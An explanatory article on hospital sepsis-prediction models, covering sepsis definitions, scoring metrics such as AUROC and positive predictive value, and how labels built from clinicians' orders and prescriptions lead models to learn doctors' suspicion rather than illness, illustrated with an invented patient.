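# Sepsis prediction and the use of clinicians' actions as labels for AI

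## Sepsis, early warning and how a prediction model is scored

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, and no laboratory test can show for certain whether a patient has it. Many hospitals, especially in the United States, therefore run computer models that continuously process each patient's electronic record and alert staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. Developers build such a model from the records of past patients. They give each record a label, sepsis or no sepsis, and a learning algorithm finds the patterns that go with each label.

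No test can supply the label, so developers derive it from the patient's record, usually relying in part on something a clinician did, such as ordering a blood culture or prescribing an antibiotic. A model trained on these labels may detect illness, a doctor's existing suspicion of illness, or both. Either ability can produce a good score, but a model that detects only the suspicion is of little use to the doctor.

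### An illness without a decisive test

The international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of about 49 million sepsis cases and 13 million deaths a year. Estimates vary with the year and the method. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) gives 14.1 million deaths with sepsis for 2019 and 21.4 million for 2021, when COVID-19 accounted for 7.89 million.

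The current definition of sepsis comes from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), which describes it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". The paper treats sepsis as a syndrome, a cluster of signs that occur together and whose underlying biology is still uncertain. To meet the definition, a patient must have an infection and failing organs, and the body's response to the infection must be causing the organ failure. Singer and colleagues acknowledged that no bedside measurement captures this causal link.

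The guideline treats sepsis as a clinical diagnosis that no single test should rule in or out. Prescott and colleagues report that blood cultures, in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from the patient's blood, are positive in only about 10 to 20 percent of patients with sepsis. Doctors identify a microbe from any source in perhaps 60 to 70 percent. Antibiotics also make a culture less likely to be positive. In one study they describe, of 325 emergency patients with very low blood pressure or signs of poor circulation, 31.4 percent of cultures were positive before antibiotics and 19.4 percent a little over an hour after. Several companies now sell rapid blood tests for sepsis, but these sort patients into risk bands rather than giving a yes or no, and for all but one of them a clinician must suspect sepsis before ordering the test. Karandeep Singh, a physician who has evaluated sepsis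 models, remarked in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that doctors can be certain after the fact about a condition that was unclear while it unfolded.

Clinicians cannot wait until they are certain of sepsis before treating it. Prescott and colleagues recommend giving antibiotics within an hour if sepsis is probable or definite, or if the patient may be in septic shock, the most dangerous form, in which the circulation fails. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow up to three hours for investigation. The guideline panel rates the evidence behind these limits as very low certainty. Most of it comes from observational studies, in which earlier antibiotics were associated with fewer deaths, most consistently in patients with shock, but the margins of error included no difference. Two randomized trials found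 no benefit from earlier antibiotics, though few of their patients were in shock and the gap in treatment times between the groups was small.

Treating suspected sepsis quickly also has drawbacks. Between 10 and 30 percent of patients whom doctors first treat for sepsis turn out to have no bacterial infection, and unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and promote resistance. An early warning is therefore useful if it speeds up treatment for patients who would otherwise have waited, without leading doctors to treat many others who don't need it.

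### From the record to an alert

An electronic health record is a time-stamped log of a patient's care. Some entries are routine, such as age, earlier diagnoses, and the temperature, pulse and blood pressure that nurses take at set intervals. Others, called clinician-initiated data, exist because a clinician decided to act. These include prescriptions, orders for blood cultures, and requests to measure lactate, a substance that rises in the blood when the body is under metabolic stress. The two categories overlap because a worried nurse takes blood pressure more often, so the frequency of readings partly reflects the nurse's concern.

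The record also grows as clinicians act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Among patients who developed sepsis, the typical record held 22 laboratory and medication orders when a clinician first ordered something that pointed to sepsis, and 79 by the time the patient met the formal criteria. A model that runs late in this process has much more data to use, and much of the added data comes from clinicians' own actions.

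The model scores a patient repeatedly during a stay. The version that Kamran and colleagues tested, sold by the records company Epic, produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its successor produces one every 15 minutes, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The median number of scores per patient was 93 at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland whose patients mostly leave sooner. Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. For the earlier model, a committee at Michigan chose six, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight.

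Evaluators judge whether an alert was right afterwards, by applying a rule to the completed record to determine whether sepsis "occurred" and when. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine suspected infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, with a rise of two or more points in an organ-failure score. They set the onset at the time a patient first met the criteria and excluded every prediction made after it. Nobody could apply this rule in full at the bedside, because parts of it, such as the requirement for at least two doses of antibiotics, depend on what happens later.

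### One patient, hour by hour

In this example, a 70-year-old man is recovering from a hip operation, and his organ-failure score starts at zero. His hospital's model runs every 15 minutes with a threshold of six. The patient and the scores are invented, but the organ-failure points follow the table that Singer's task force published.

| Time | What enters the record | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
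| 08:00 | Temperature 37.0 °C, pulse 82, normal blood pressure | 2 |
| 10:00 | Temperature 38.7 °C, pulse 108 | 4 |
| 10:40 | Nurse's note: shivering, "not himself"; the nurse phones the doctor | 4 |
| 11:15 | Doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate test | 5 |
| 11:45 | Doctor prescribes an antibiotic and the nurse starts it | 5 |
| 12:00 | No new measurements | 7 (alert) |
| 13:30 | Mean arterial pressure falls to 66 mm Hg: one organ-failure point | 8 |
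| 15:00 | Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, comes back at 1.5 mg/dL: one more point | 9 |

At 15:00 the patient has his two points, and a second dose of antibiotic that evening completes the evidence of suspected infection, so the rule dates his sepsis to 15:00. An evaluator would count the noon alert as a success because it came three hours before that time. But it came 45 minutes after the doctor's first order, when the patient was already receiving an antibiotic. The new prescription had raised the score above the threshold, with no change in the record of his body since the previous score. This could happen with a real model, since Epic's first one used antibiotics as an input.

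If the doctor had stopped the drug after one dose, the case would not have met the rule for sepsis as Wong and colleagues applied it, even with the same fever, blood pressure and kidney function.

The sequence of events in the table is typical. Kamran and colleagues, who used a different definition of sepsis, found that in 84.8 percent of stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a culture or a lactate test before the formal criteria were met. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met.

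Researchers use the earliest such order as the recognition time, a rough stand-in for the moment a clinician began to suspect sepsis. Lactate was the most common first order, but doctors also measure it for other reasons, so the recognition time can fall before anyone has thought of sepsis. It can also fall too late, as in the invented case, where the nurse was worried 35 minutes before the doctor ordered anything.

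### Counting hits and false alarms

In an example with six hospital stays, each stay is given the highest score it reached. The two patients who developed sepsis had top scores of 9 and 4, and the other four had top scores of 7, 3, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 6, the model alerts on the patients who scored 9 and 7.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here one of two. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the labelled event, also one of two. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag, three of four. All three change if the hospital moves the threshold.

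Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Pairing each of the two cases with each of the four non-cases gives eight pairs. The case with a score of 9 ranks above all four non-cases, and the case with a score of 4 ranks above all but the one with a score of 7. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

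The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how many alerts staff will have to handle, and when the event is rare, most alerts can be false even if the AUROC is high. At MetroHealth, the newer Epic model reached an AUROC of 0.92 in a population where 1.8 percent of patient visits led to sepsis. Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of cases, and specificity there was 96 percent. Out of 10,000 visits, 180 involve sepsis, and the model flags 108 of them. It also wrongly flags 4 percent of the other 9,820, or about 393. Of the roughly 500 flagged visits, 108, or about 22 percent, met the criteria for sepsis. The published figure is 20 percent; the difference comes from rounding the specificity.

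In general terms, with p for the share of patients who develop sepsis:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. At Oregon Health & Science University the same model had a lower AUROC, 0.85, and a lower specificity, yet its positive predictive value was higher, at 26 percent, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. False alarms take time to check, and staff who get too many begin to disregard true alarms as well, which is called alert fatigue.

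These calculations score each visit once, which is called encounter-level evaluation. Prediction-level evaluation scores every prediction the model makes, and it can make the same model look very different. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the newer Epic model both ways on 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset and 0.62 when they used every score. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. If only the highest score is used, a patient with one high score and fifty low ones before onset counts as a correct prediction. Neither method is wrong, but prediction-level evaluation is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert on the screen.

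Lead time is the interval between the first alert and the event that evaluators score it against. Only patients whom the model flagged have a lead time, so missed cases do not lower the average. A long lead time is not always a good sign. At MetroHealth, a quarter of the lead times Wong and colleagues measured were longer than 27 hours. An alert that early may have more to do with a patient's general frailty than with an infection that has begun, but it still counts as a hit if sepsis follows during the stay.

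### What a high score leaves open

A construct is something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, in this case sepsis. A proxy target is the recorded quantity used as the label in its place. Singer and colleagues wrote that counting sepsis cases will necessarily involve proxies, such as the start of antibiotics, because doctors seldom have microbiological confirmation when they start treatment. Label leakage occurs when a model uses inputs that reveal the label but would not help, or would not yet exist, when someone needs the prediction.

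Some leaks are errors of timing. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) points out that billing codes for a hospital stay become final only after the patient has gone home, so a model that uses them to predict events during that stay relies on information that was not yet available. Other leaks are harder to spot. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes a developer who cuts off sepsis patients' records at onset but keeps everyone else's until discharge. Anything typical of the last day in hospital, such as coming off a ventilator, then reveals that the patient did not have sepsis. The same paper lists the start of antibiotics as a leak, although the prescription is already in the record when the model runs and so breaks no rule of timing. The clinician who prescribed them had already concluded that the patient had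 sepsis.

A high score on the usual measures does not show whether a model provides information the clinician lacks. Suppose a second model receives only the invented patient's vital signs and nurses' notes. Its score crosses the threshold at 10:15 because of the fever and pulse, and reaches the same peak of 8 before 15:00. This model would have warned the doctor an hour before the first order, but an encounter-level AUROC, calculated from the highest score before the formal onset, would give both models the same credit for this patient.

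## What a model learns when the label is a clinician's action: the theory

Both models in the invented case received full credit because the label contains the doctor's decision. The consequence can be derived in one line of algebra and holds for any learning algorithm.

### The label as a product

Take one patient at one moment, and let x stand for everything the model receives from the record. Let A equal 1 if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics for this patient, and 0 if they do not. Let O equal 1 if the record shows organ dysfunction. A label in the style of Sepsis-3 requires both, so

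Y = A × O

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, also write the definition as an infection condition multiplied by an organ-failure condition. The formula has no term for sepsis itself, and it leaves out the timing rules, which do not affect the argument.

Y is 1 only when A and O are both 1, so the ordinary rule for joint probabilities gives

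P(Y = 1 | x) = P(A = 1 | x) × P(O = 1 | A = 1, x)

The left side is the probability a model estimates when it trains on Y. Training usually minimizes a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model predicts exactly this probability, and ranking patients by it gives the highest possible AUROC against Y with those inputs. The first factor on the right is the clinicians' rate of suspicion, which is the share of patients with records like x whom they culture and treat. A well-trained model has to reproduce this rate, because ignoring it would make its predictions of Y worse. More data and a better algorithm make the model reproduce the rate more accurately and do not remove it from the predictions.

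Suppose two kinds of patient have sepsis equally often. Doctors culture and treat 80 percent of those with a fever and low blood pressure, but only 20 percent of those who are old, confused and have no fever. If 75 percent of the treated patients in each group have organ dysfunction, a well-trained model gives the first group a score of 0.60 and the second a score of 0.15, solely because doctors treat the groups differently. Something similar happens in practice. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier reports that patients with sepsis often reach the emergency department with vague symptoms and no obviously abnormal vital signs, and that these patients are the most likely to get antibiotics late.

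An alert threshold can make matters worse. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, although the doctors found one in five of the second group. This is one way a model can "reproduce and even magnify" existing errors in health care, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer put it in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They attribute the danger to imperfect measurement of both the inputs and the outcome in health data. The same algebra applies to any label that records a decision, including the choices people make between two answers when they help train language models.

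Removing orders and prescriptions from the inputs stops the model from reading the decision directly, but the first factor remains, because doctors react to other information in the record. *Clinical factors associated with rapid treatment of sepsis* describes a model that predicts how quickly doctors will treat a patient, and most of its influential inputs came from vital signs. If the orders stay among the inputs, the first factor jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the doctor places them, which is why the invented patient's score rose at noon.

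The second factor is sometimes close to 1. In the surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim that Hagmann and colleagues studied, nearly everyone was sick enough to meet the organ-failure condition. Only 522 of 28,122 observations with a suspected infection did not meet it, so the second factor was about 0.98. In those data, a "sepsis" label was practically the same as a "suspected infection" label.

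### A thousand patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Clinicians culture and treat 70 of the 100. They also treat 30 patients whose organ dysfunction has another cause, such as heart failure or dehydration. All 100 treated patients meet both conditions for a positive label. The other 900 get a negative label, although 30 of them have sepsis.

Now compare a perfect detector, which flags exactly the patients with sepsis, with a model that flags exactly the patients whom the clinicians treat.

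| | Perfect detector | Copy of the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against the label | 70% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value against the label | 70% | 100% |
| AUROC against the label | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity for real sepsis | 100% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value for real sepsis | 100% | 70% |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 0 | 30 |

An evaluator who has only the label would choose the copy over the detector, because the detector loses marks on the patients for whom it would be most useful. Its alerts for the 30 patients the doctors overlooked count as false alarms, and when it does not flag the 30 who received antibiotics they did not need, they count as missed cases.

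Testing on new patients would not reveal the mistake. If a second hospital has doctors with similar habits and builds its label by the same rule, the copy will score better there too. Jacobs and Wallach describe the general problem in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which brought to computer science the checks that social scientists apply to quantities they cannot observe, such as socioeconomic status. One check is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. They warn that agreement gives false reassurance if nobody has properly validated the other measures. Their example is a score used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

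Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish prediction on new data from what they call predictive validity, which is whether a measure is related to relevant facts that were not used to build it. For a sepsis label, testing this would mean checking whether patients with a positive label die more often than similar patients without one. A high AUROC on held-out records does not show whether they do.

### Five routes to a misleading score

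People often use "leakage" for everything that can go wrong here. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) cites a description of it as "one of the top ten data mining mistakes". *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in published models of civil war, complex machine learning no longer did substantively better than decades-old statistical models. But a model can also get an undeserved score without leakage. It helps to distinguish five causes of undeserved scores, because their remedies differ.

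The crudest form of label leakage is the use of inputs recorded after onset. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* shows how much this can inflate a score. Models trained to predict death in hospital from only the billing codes of the same stay reached AUROCs of about 0.97. Among the most predictive codes were "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". The paper also reviewed 92 published models that predicted an event during a hospital stay, all built on one family of public intensive care databases. It found that 37 had used such codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. In principle, the fix is simply to give the model only what the hospital's system had already stored when the prediction was due.

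That fix does not remove inputs that record suspicion before formal onset. A blood-culture order placed at 11:15 is already in the record when a model makes a prediction at noon. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure, which they call trivial if the prescription is already known. They did not divide this kind of leakage into subtypes, because deciding whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem. Researchers can disagree about the same input. In *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, antibiotics were among the top inputs of a model meant to predict sepsis four hours ahead. The researchers took the connection between antibiotics and the definition of sepsis as a sign that the model was easy to interpret and suited to clinical use, but the high ranking of antibiotics is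 at least as good a sign that doctors had already started treatment.

Whether a test was ordered also reflects clinicians' suspicion. In the emergency patients on whom Prasad and colleagues trained their own models, 99 percent of those with sepsis had a lactate measurement at some point, against 49 percent of those without. Knowing only whether lactate was measured, and not the result, would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.75 in that group. The figure would differ in an ordinary emergency department, because the researchers had added patients with low blood pressure who received antibiotics. Prasad and colleagues also point to another team's sepsis model, whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999, so patients with no lactate test were given an impossibly low lactate value.

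Prasad and colleagues warn of what they call an awareness deadlock. The doctor does not suspect sepsis and orders no tests, the model gives a low score because there are no tests, and the low score reassures the doctor. They argue that such a model would be worse than none. They present the deadlock as a theoretical risk and did not observe it on a ward.

A separate problem is that labels can be circular, meaning that a rule computes them from quantities the model also receives. This can happen even when the label doesn't depend on a clinician's suspicion. For example, the liver part of the organ-failure score depends only on bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, with cut-offs at 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9 milligrams per decilitre. Hagmann and colleagues confirmed by experiment that a model that receives bilirubin can reconstruct those cut-offs and appear to have learned about liver function. Sepsis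 research is heavily exposed to this problem, since all but one of the 22 studies in a review they cite used rules such as Sepsis-3 to make their labels.

The same thing happens elsewhere in medicine. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism screening models that receive the questionnaire answers used to calculate the label. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* finds that many models predict kidney disease from the laboratory values that define it. It concludes that such models may be useful for sorting patients automatically, but that a high score is not evidence that they can predict the disease early.

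With selective labels, outcomes are observed only for some people, and a human decision determines which. The usual example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail. Courts can observe whether defendants return only if a judge releases them, and judges do not release people at random. In medicine, developers often go a step further and record an untested patient as "no sepsis" instead of leaving the unknown outcome blank. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call this disparate censorship. If doctors test one group less readily than another with the same symptoms, a model trained on these labels will underestimate that group's risk. Chang and Wiens give the example of women, whom doctors test too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on their records may recommend testing women less often. Removing inputs does not fix this, because the error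 is in the label.

The last route is treatment that prevents the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* retells the best-known case. A 1997 model predicted which patients with pneumonia would survive, and its developers hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would have been dangerous. Later researchers changed the model's weight for asthma by hand. The paper argues that this missed the point, because the model had correctly predicted how patients do with the usual care, while its users wanted to know how they would do without it.

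Early antibiotics may stop an infection before any organ fails. O and Y are then both 0, and a patient whom a doctor treated in time enters the training data as someone who never had sepsis. This lowers the second factor in the factorization wherever doctors are quick and effective. It also distorts the evaluation of a model in use, because an alert that leads to successful treatment counts as a false positive.

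### When suspicion is worth learning

The clinician's action is a source of information as well as contamination, because doctors and nurses examine the patient and what they do afterwards may reflect things recorded nowhere else. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites an example. On average, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. The decision to test at that hour was more informative about survival than the test result.

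Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also tested how well models could predict outcomes from what staff did, without the results. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using age and similar details, facts known on arrival, and the items billed on the first day. The data showed that a blood culture or a heart tracing had been done, but included no test results or temperatures. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the whole record. It was 0.82 against 0.86 for a long stay, and 0.71 against 0.77 for readmission within 30 days. The models came fairly close to the published one, but the comparison is rough because the published model used data from two hospitals and theirs used data from 973. Simple facts about the patient and the provider also accounted for much of their models' performance.

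They read this as a warning and describe such models as looking over the clinician's shoulder. A doctor who orders a test out of worry and gets a normal result can dismiss the concern, while a model that relies on the order may keep reporting high risk. But they grant that the models have some value, and *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* defends their use more strongly. Radiologists want to know who ordered a scan and why, and the paper sees no reason why a model should not use the same information if it can infer it from the record.

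A stronger argument for labels of this kind is that a model can learn to rank patients correctly even when many of the labels are wrong. In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose that the 30 whom doctors treated without need had organ dysfunction from a cause other than sepsis, and that another 120 patients like them received no antibiotics. Doctors then treated one in five of these 150 patients. Suppose also that doctors missed 30 sepsis cases by accident, because they were busy or tired, and that in the record these cases look just like the 70 they treated. A model that receives only the patients' physical state, and can tell the groups apart, will then give a score of 0.7 to everyone with sepsis, 0.2 to the 150 with other organ dysfunction, and 0 to the rest. It ranks every patient with sepsis, including those whom doctors missed, above every patient without it, even though 60 of the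 labels it learned from were wrong.

So a model can learn from clinicians' decisions and still do better than the clinicians. It averages over many of them, and can in effect tell a tired doctor what most colleagues would have suspected. (Against the label it would still lose to the copy.)

All of this depends on the misses being accidental. If the 30 overlooked patients had no fever, and doctors never suspect sepsis in patients like them, the model gives them a score of 0, which is lower than the score it gives the 150 patients who don't have sepsis. The model has then learned to miss the same patients the doctors miss. Most hospitals presumably have both kinds of miss, and the argument over action-based labels is largely about how common each kind is.

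### What the records cannot settle

The proportion cannot be found in the data, because the records show which patients doctors seldom treat but not whether the doctors were wrong.

In the example, 150 patients have organ dysfunction and received no antibiotics, and 30 of them have sepsis. If those 30 had heart failure instead, the doctors would have been right to hold back. If all 150 had sepsis, the doctors would have missed 150 cases. Every temperature, order and prescription in the record could be the same in all three scenarios, in which case the labels and any model trained on them would be the same too. A million more records would give a more precise estimate of P(A = 1 | x), but the share of all patients whose sepsis was missed could still be anywhere from 0 to 15 percent. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and only an added assumption or a new kind of observation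 can solve it.

Chang and Wiens set out the assumption that would do it. Let D be the illness and T the decision to test. If

P(D = 1 | x) = P(D = 1 | x, T = 1)

then tested patients can stand in for untested ones with the same record. This needs tested and untested patients who look alike in the record to be equally likely to be ill, and it needs the test to reveal the truth. It also needs some patients of every kind to have had the test.

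All of these are harder to rely on in sepsis, because no test settles whether a patient has it and doctors act on things that the record lacks, such as a patient's colour or how much pain they seem to be in. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019) shows how such gaps can mislead in research on heart attacks. Its model picked out untested patients who seemed to be at high risk. Adding the patients' electrocardiograms lowered the predicted risk of the most alarming of them, so part of what had looked like error by the doctors came from their having information that the model lacked.

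The need for some tested patients of every kind is no easier to meet. Doctors often follow something close to a rule, testing only patients with certain symptoms, which leaves no test results from which to learn about the others. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the record contains everything the experts saw. It proposes that the model treat the experts' choice as the right answer when they nearly always make the same one and there is reason to think that expertise explains it. That is sensible for a patient with a broken leg, but for the patient without a fever it assumes that doctors are right not to test, which is the point in dispute. Chang and Wiens offer another correction, but it also doesn't help with patients who had no chance of being tested, and they had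 to simulate some or all of the data to check it against true outcomes.

The theory also does not show how much harm the label does. The factorization holds even in a hospital where doctors recognize nearly every case. If they treated 98 of the 100 patients with sepsis and two others with organ dysfunction, a perfect detector would score 98 percent on both measures against the label, and few people would mind the difference. In a real system, the harm depends on how often doctors are wrong, whether their mistakes follow a pattern, which of their actions the model receives, and how long before treatment it has to give its warning. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends redefining the label without the antibiotics and seeing whether the model still performs, a partial check that any developer can run. A large drop would show that the score had depended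 on the prescriptions, but even if the drop were small, the label could still depend on doctors' decisions to order cultures.

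## How far definitions of sepsis and clinicians' judgments agree

Researchers, hospitals and US government agencies use several definitions of sepsis. The labels based on these definitions depend on clinicians' decisions to different degrees and at different points. Changing the definition also changes which patients count as septic and when their sepsis is considered to begin.

### From inflammation to organ failure

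The first consensus definition came from a conference in 1991, when specialists understood sepsis as inflammation of the whole body in response to an infection. They named this inflammation the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) and required at least two of four signs:

- a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C
- a pulse above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in arterial blood
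- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10 percent immature cells

SIRS due to an infection was defined as sepsis, and sepsis with failing organs as "severe sepsis". A second conference in 2001 lengthened the list of signs but kept the underlying idea.

Singer and colleagues objected that many hospital patients have two SIRS signs and never develop an infection. In intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, the criteria also missed one in eight patients with an infection and new organ failure, because these patients had fewer than two signs. Sepsis-3, which Singer's task force published in 2016, therefore made organ failure part of the definition of sepsis and dropped the term "severe sepsis" as redundant.

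*Activity and Outcomes of a Multidisciplinary Sepsis Unit* describes a hospital team that used a version of the 2001 criteria for thirteen years and did not switch to Sepsis-3, so that its figures would stay comparable. *Sepsis Definitions*, a critique of Medicare's rules, misstates the Sepsis-3 criterion as two points on qSOFA, a quick bedside check of breathing, blood pressure and alertness. Singer's task force had offered qSOFA only as a prompt to look for organ failure. The 2026 guideline by Prescott and colleagues shortens the definition to "life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection", which leaves out the body's dysregulated response.

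### The rule for Sepsis-3

To apply Sepsis-3 to a database, researchers have to define "suspected infection" using entries in patients' records. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) did this for the task force in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*. They counted an infection as suspected if a patient received non-preventive antibiotics and staff took a sample of blood, urine or another body fluid for culture. If the sample came first, a doctor had to order the antibiotic within 72 hours. If the antibiotic came first, staff had to take the sample within 24 hours. They dated the onset of infection to the earlier of the two events.

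A patient has sepsis if the SOFA organ-failure score rises by two points or more between 48 hours before the onset of suspected infection and 24 hours after it. The starting score is assumed to be zero unless doctors know that the patient's organs were already impaired.

Even the two papers that set out this rule in 2016 differ slightly. When the sample comes first, Singer and colleagues require the patient to receive the antibiotic within 72 hours, while Seymour and colleagues require only an order. Seymour's team also tried narrower windows for the organ-failure score, including one of three hours on either side of onset. Some patients can therefore have different labels in two data sets that both use "Sepsis-3".

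SOFA gives each of six organ systems zero to four points. The table shows how a patient gets the first two points and where clinicians' actions affect the score.

| Organ system | One point | Two points | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (oxygen in arterial blood, in mm Hg, divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in) | Below 400 | Below 300 | Order the blood sample; three or four points also require breathing support |
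| Clotting (platelets per microlitre) | Below 150,000 | Below 100,000 | Order the blood test |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | Order the blood test |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg | Dobutamine, or low-dose dopamine | Prescribe the drug |
| Nervous system (Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is fully alert) | 13–14 | 10–12 | Examine the patient |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | Order the blood test |

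Treatment most directly affects the SOFA score for circulation. Low blood pressure is worth one point, however low it falls, and a patient gets a second point only after a doctor prescribes a drug to support the circulation. Blood testing affects scores less visibly. Seymour and colleagues note that clinical risk scores usually treat a missing value as normal, so an organ that nobody tests scores zero. In their data, Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California, which were running a campaign to promote the lactate test, measured lactate in 57 percent of patients with suspected infection, while the other groups of hospitals measured it in fewer than 10 percent. Lactate is not part of SOFA, but the difference shows how much a record can depend on local policy.

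So the factor O in the formula A × O also depends partly on what clinicians do.

### Rules for counting, grading and paying

Public agencies need definitions of sepsis to track how common and how deadly it is. Until 2017, national estimates for the United States relied on billing codes, which seemed to show that sepsis was becoming more common and less deadly. According to *Sepsis in silico*, hospitals coded sepsis more often over those years but coded the usual underlying infections at the same rate or less often. Greater awareness and financial incentives may explain the trend better than any change in patients' health.

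The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore funded a definition that relies on clinical data, the Adult Sepsis Event. Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, set out the version they computed. The patient must have a culture and at least four days of antibiotics that overlap a window from 48 hours before the culture order to 48 hours after it. Patients who die or go home before the fourth day can still qualify. The patient must also have at least one of the following:

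- the start of mechanical ventilation
- the start of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure
- a doubling of creatinine, or a fall of half in the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood
- a doubling of bilirubin
- a fall of half in the platelet count, or a count of 100,000 per microlitre or less

Ordering a culture and giving antibiotics, ventilation or vasopressors are all clinicians' actions, and doctors renew the decision to give antibiotics over several days. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* warns that the ventilator and vasopressor criteria bias the count towards patients who are eligible for aggressive care and have access to an intensive care unit. If a frail patient and the doctors decide against a ventilator, failing lungs alone will not count as a sepsis event.

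The same paper reports that the rule has a sensitivity of 70 percent, a specificity of 98 percent and a positive predictive value of 70 percent. For a Swedish program that applies Sepsis-3 automatically, it reports 89, 99 and 88 percent. These higher figures measure how well the program finds patients who meet Sepsis-3, which a program could do perfectly while repeating every weakness of that definition.

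Medicare grades hospitals on their sepsis care with SEP-1, which still uses the SIRS signs. It requires a clinician's written suspicion of infection, two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another. Researchers who work with large databases use a simplified version that a computer can apply.

Billing codes remain in use because hospitals are paid according to them. In the United States, the health department inspector general's *Medicare Inpatient Hospital Billing for Sepsis* (2024) raised the concern that hospitals may be taking advantage of the older, broader definition that Medicare recognizes, since they have a financial incentive to do so. ACDIS's *FY 2027 IPPS final rule released, increasing Medicare rates by 2.3%* reports that Medicare is also adding readmissions after a sepsis stay to its hospital readmissions program, though the measure will not affect payments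 in its first year. A model trained on billing codes would learn hospitals' billing habits as well as the clinical signs of sepsis.

The rules can give very different results for the same patient, as the invented hip patient shows. At 10:00 he had two SIRS signs, a temperature of 38.7 °C and a pulse of 108, so by the 1991 definition he had sepsis as soon as his doctor presumed an infection, around 11:15. Under the Sepsis-3 rule his infection also began at 11:15, with the culture, but his score did not reach two points until 15:00. An evaluator who dates sepsis from the onset of infection would count the noon alert as 45 minutes late, while one who dates it from the second point would count the alert as three hours early. He might never count as an Adult Sepsis Event. His creatinine of 1.5 is a doubling only if it started at 0.75 or lower, and his doctor would also have to keep him on antibiotics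 for four days.

### The same patients under three definitions

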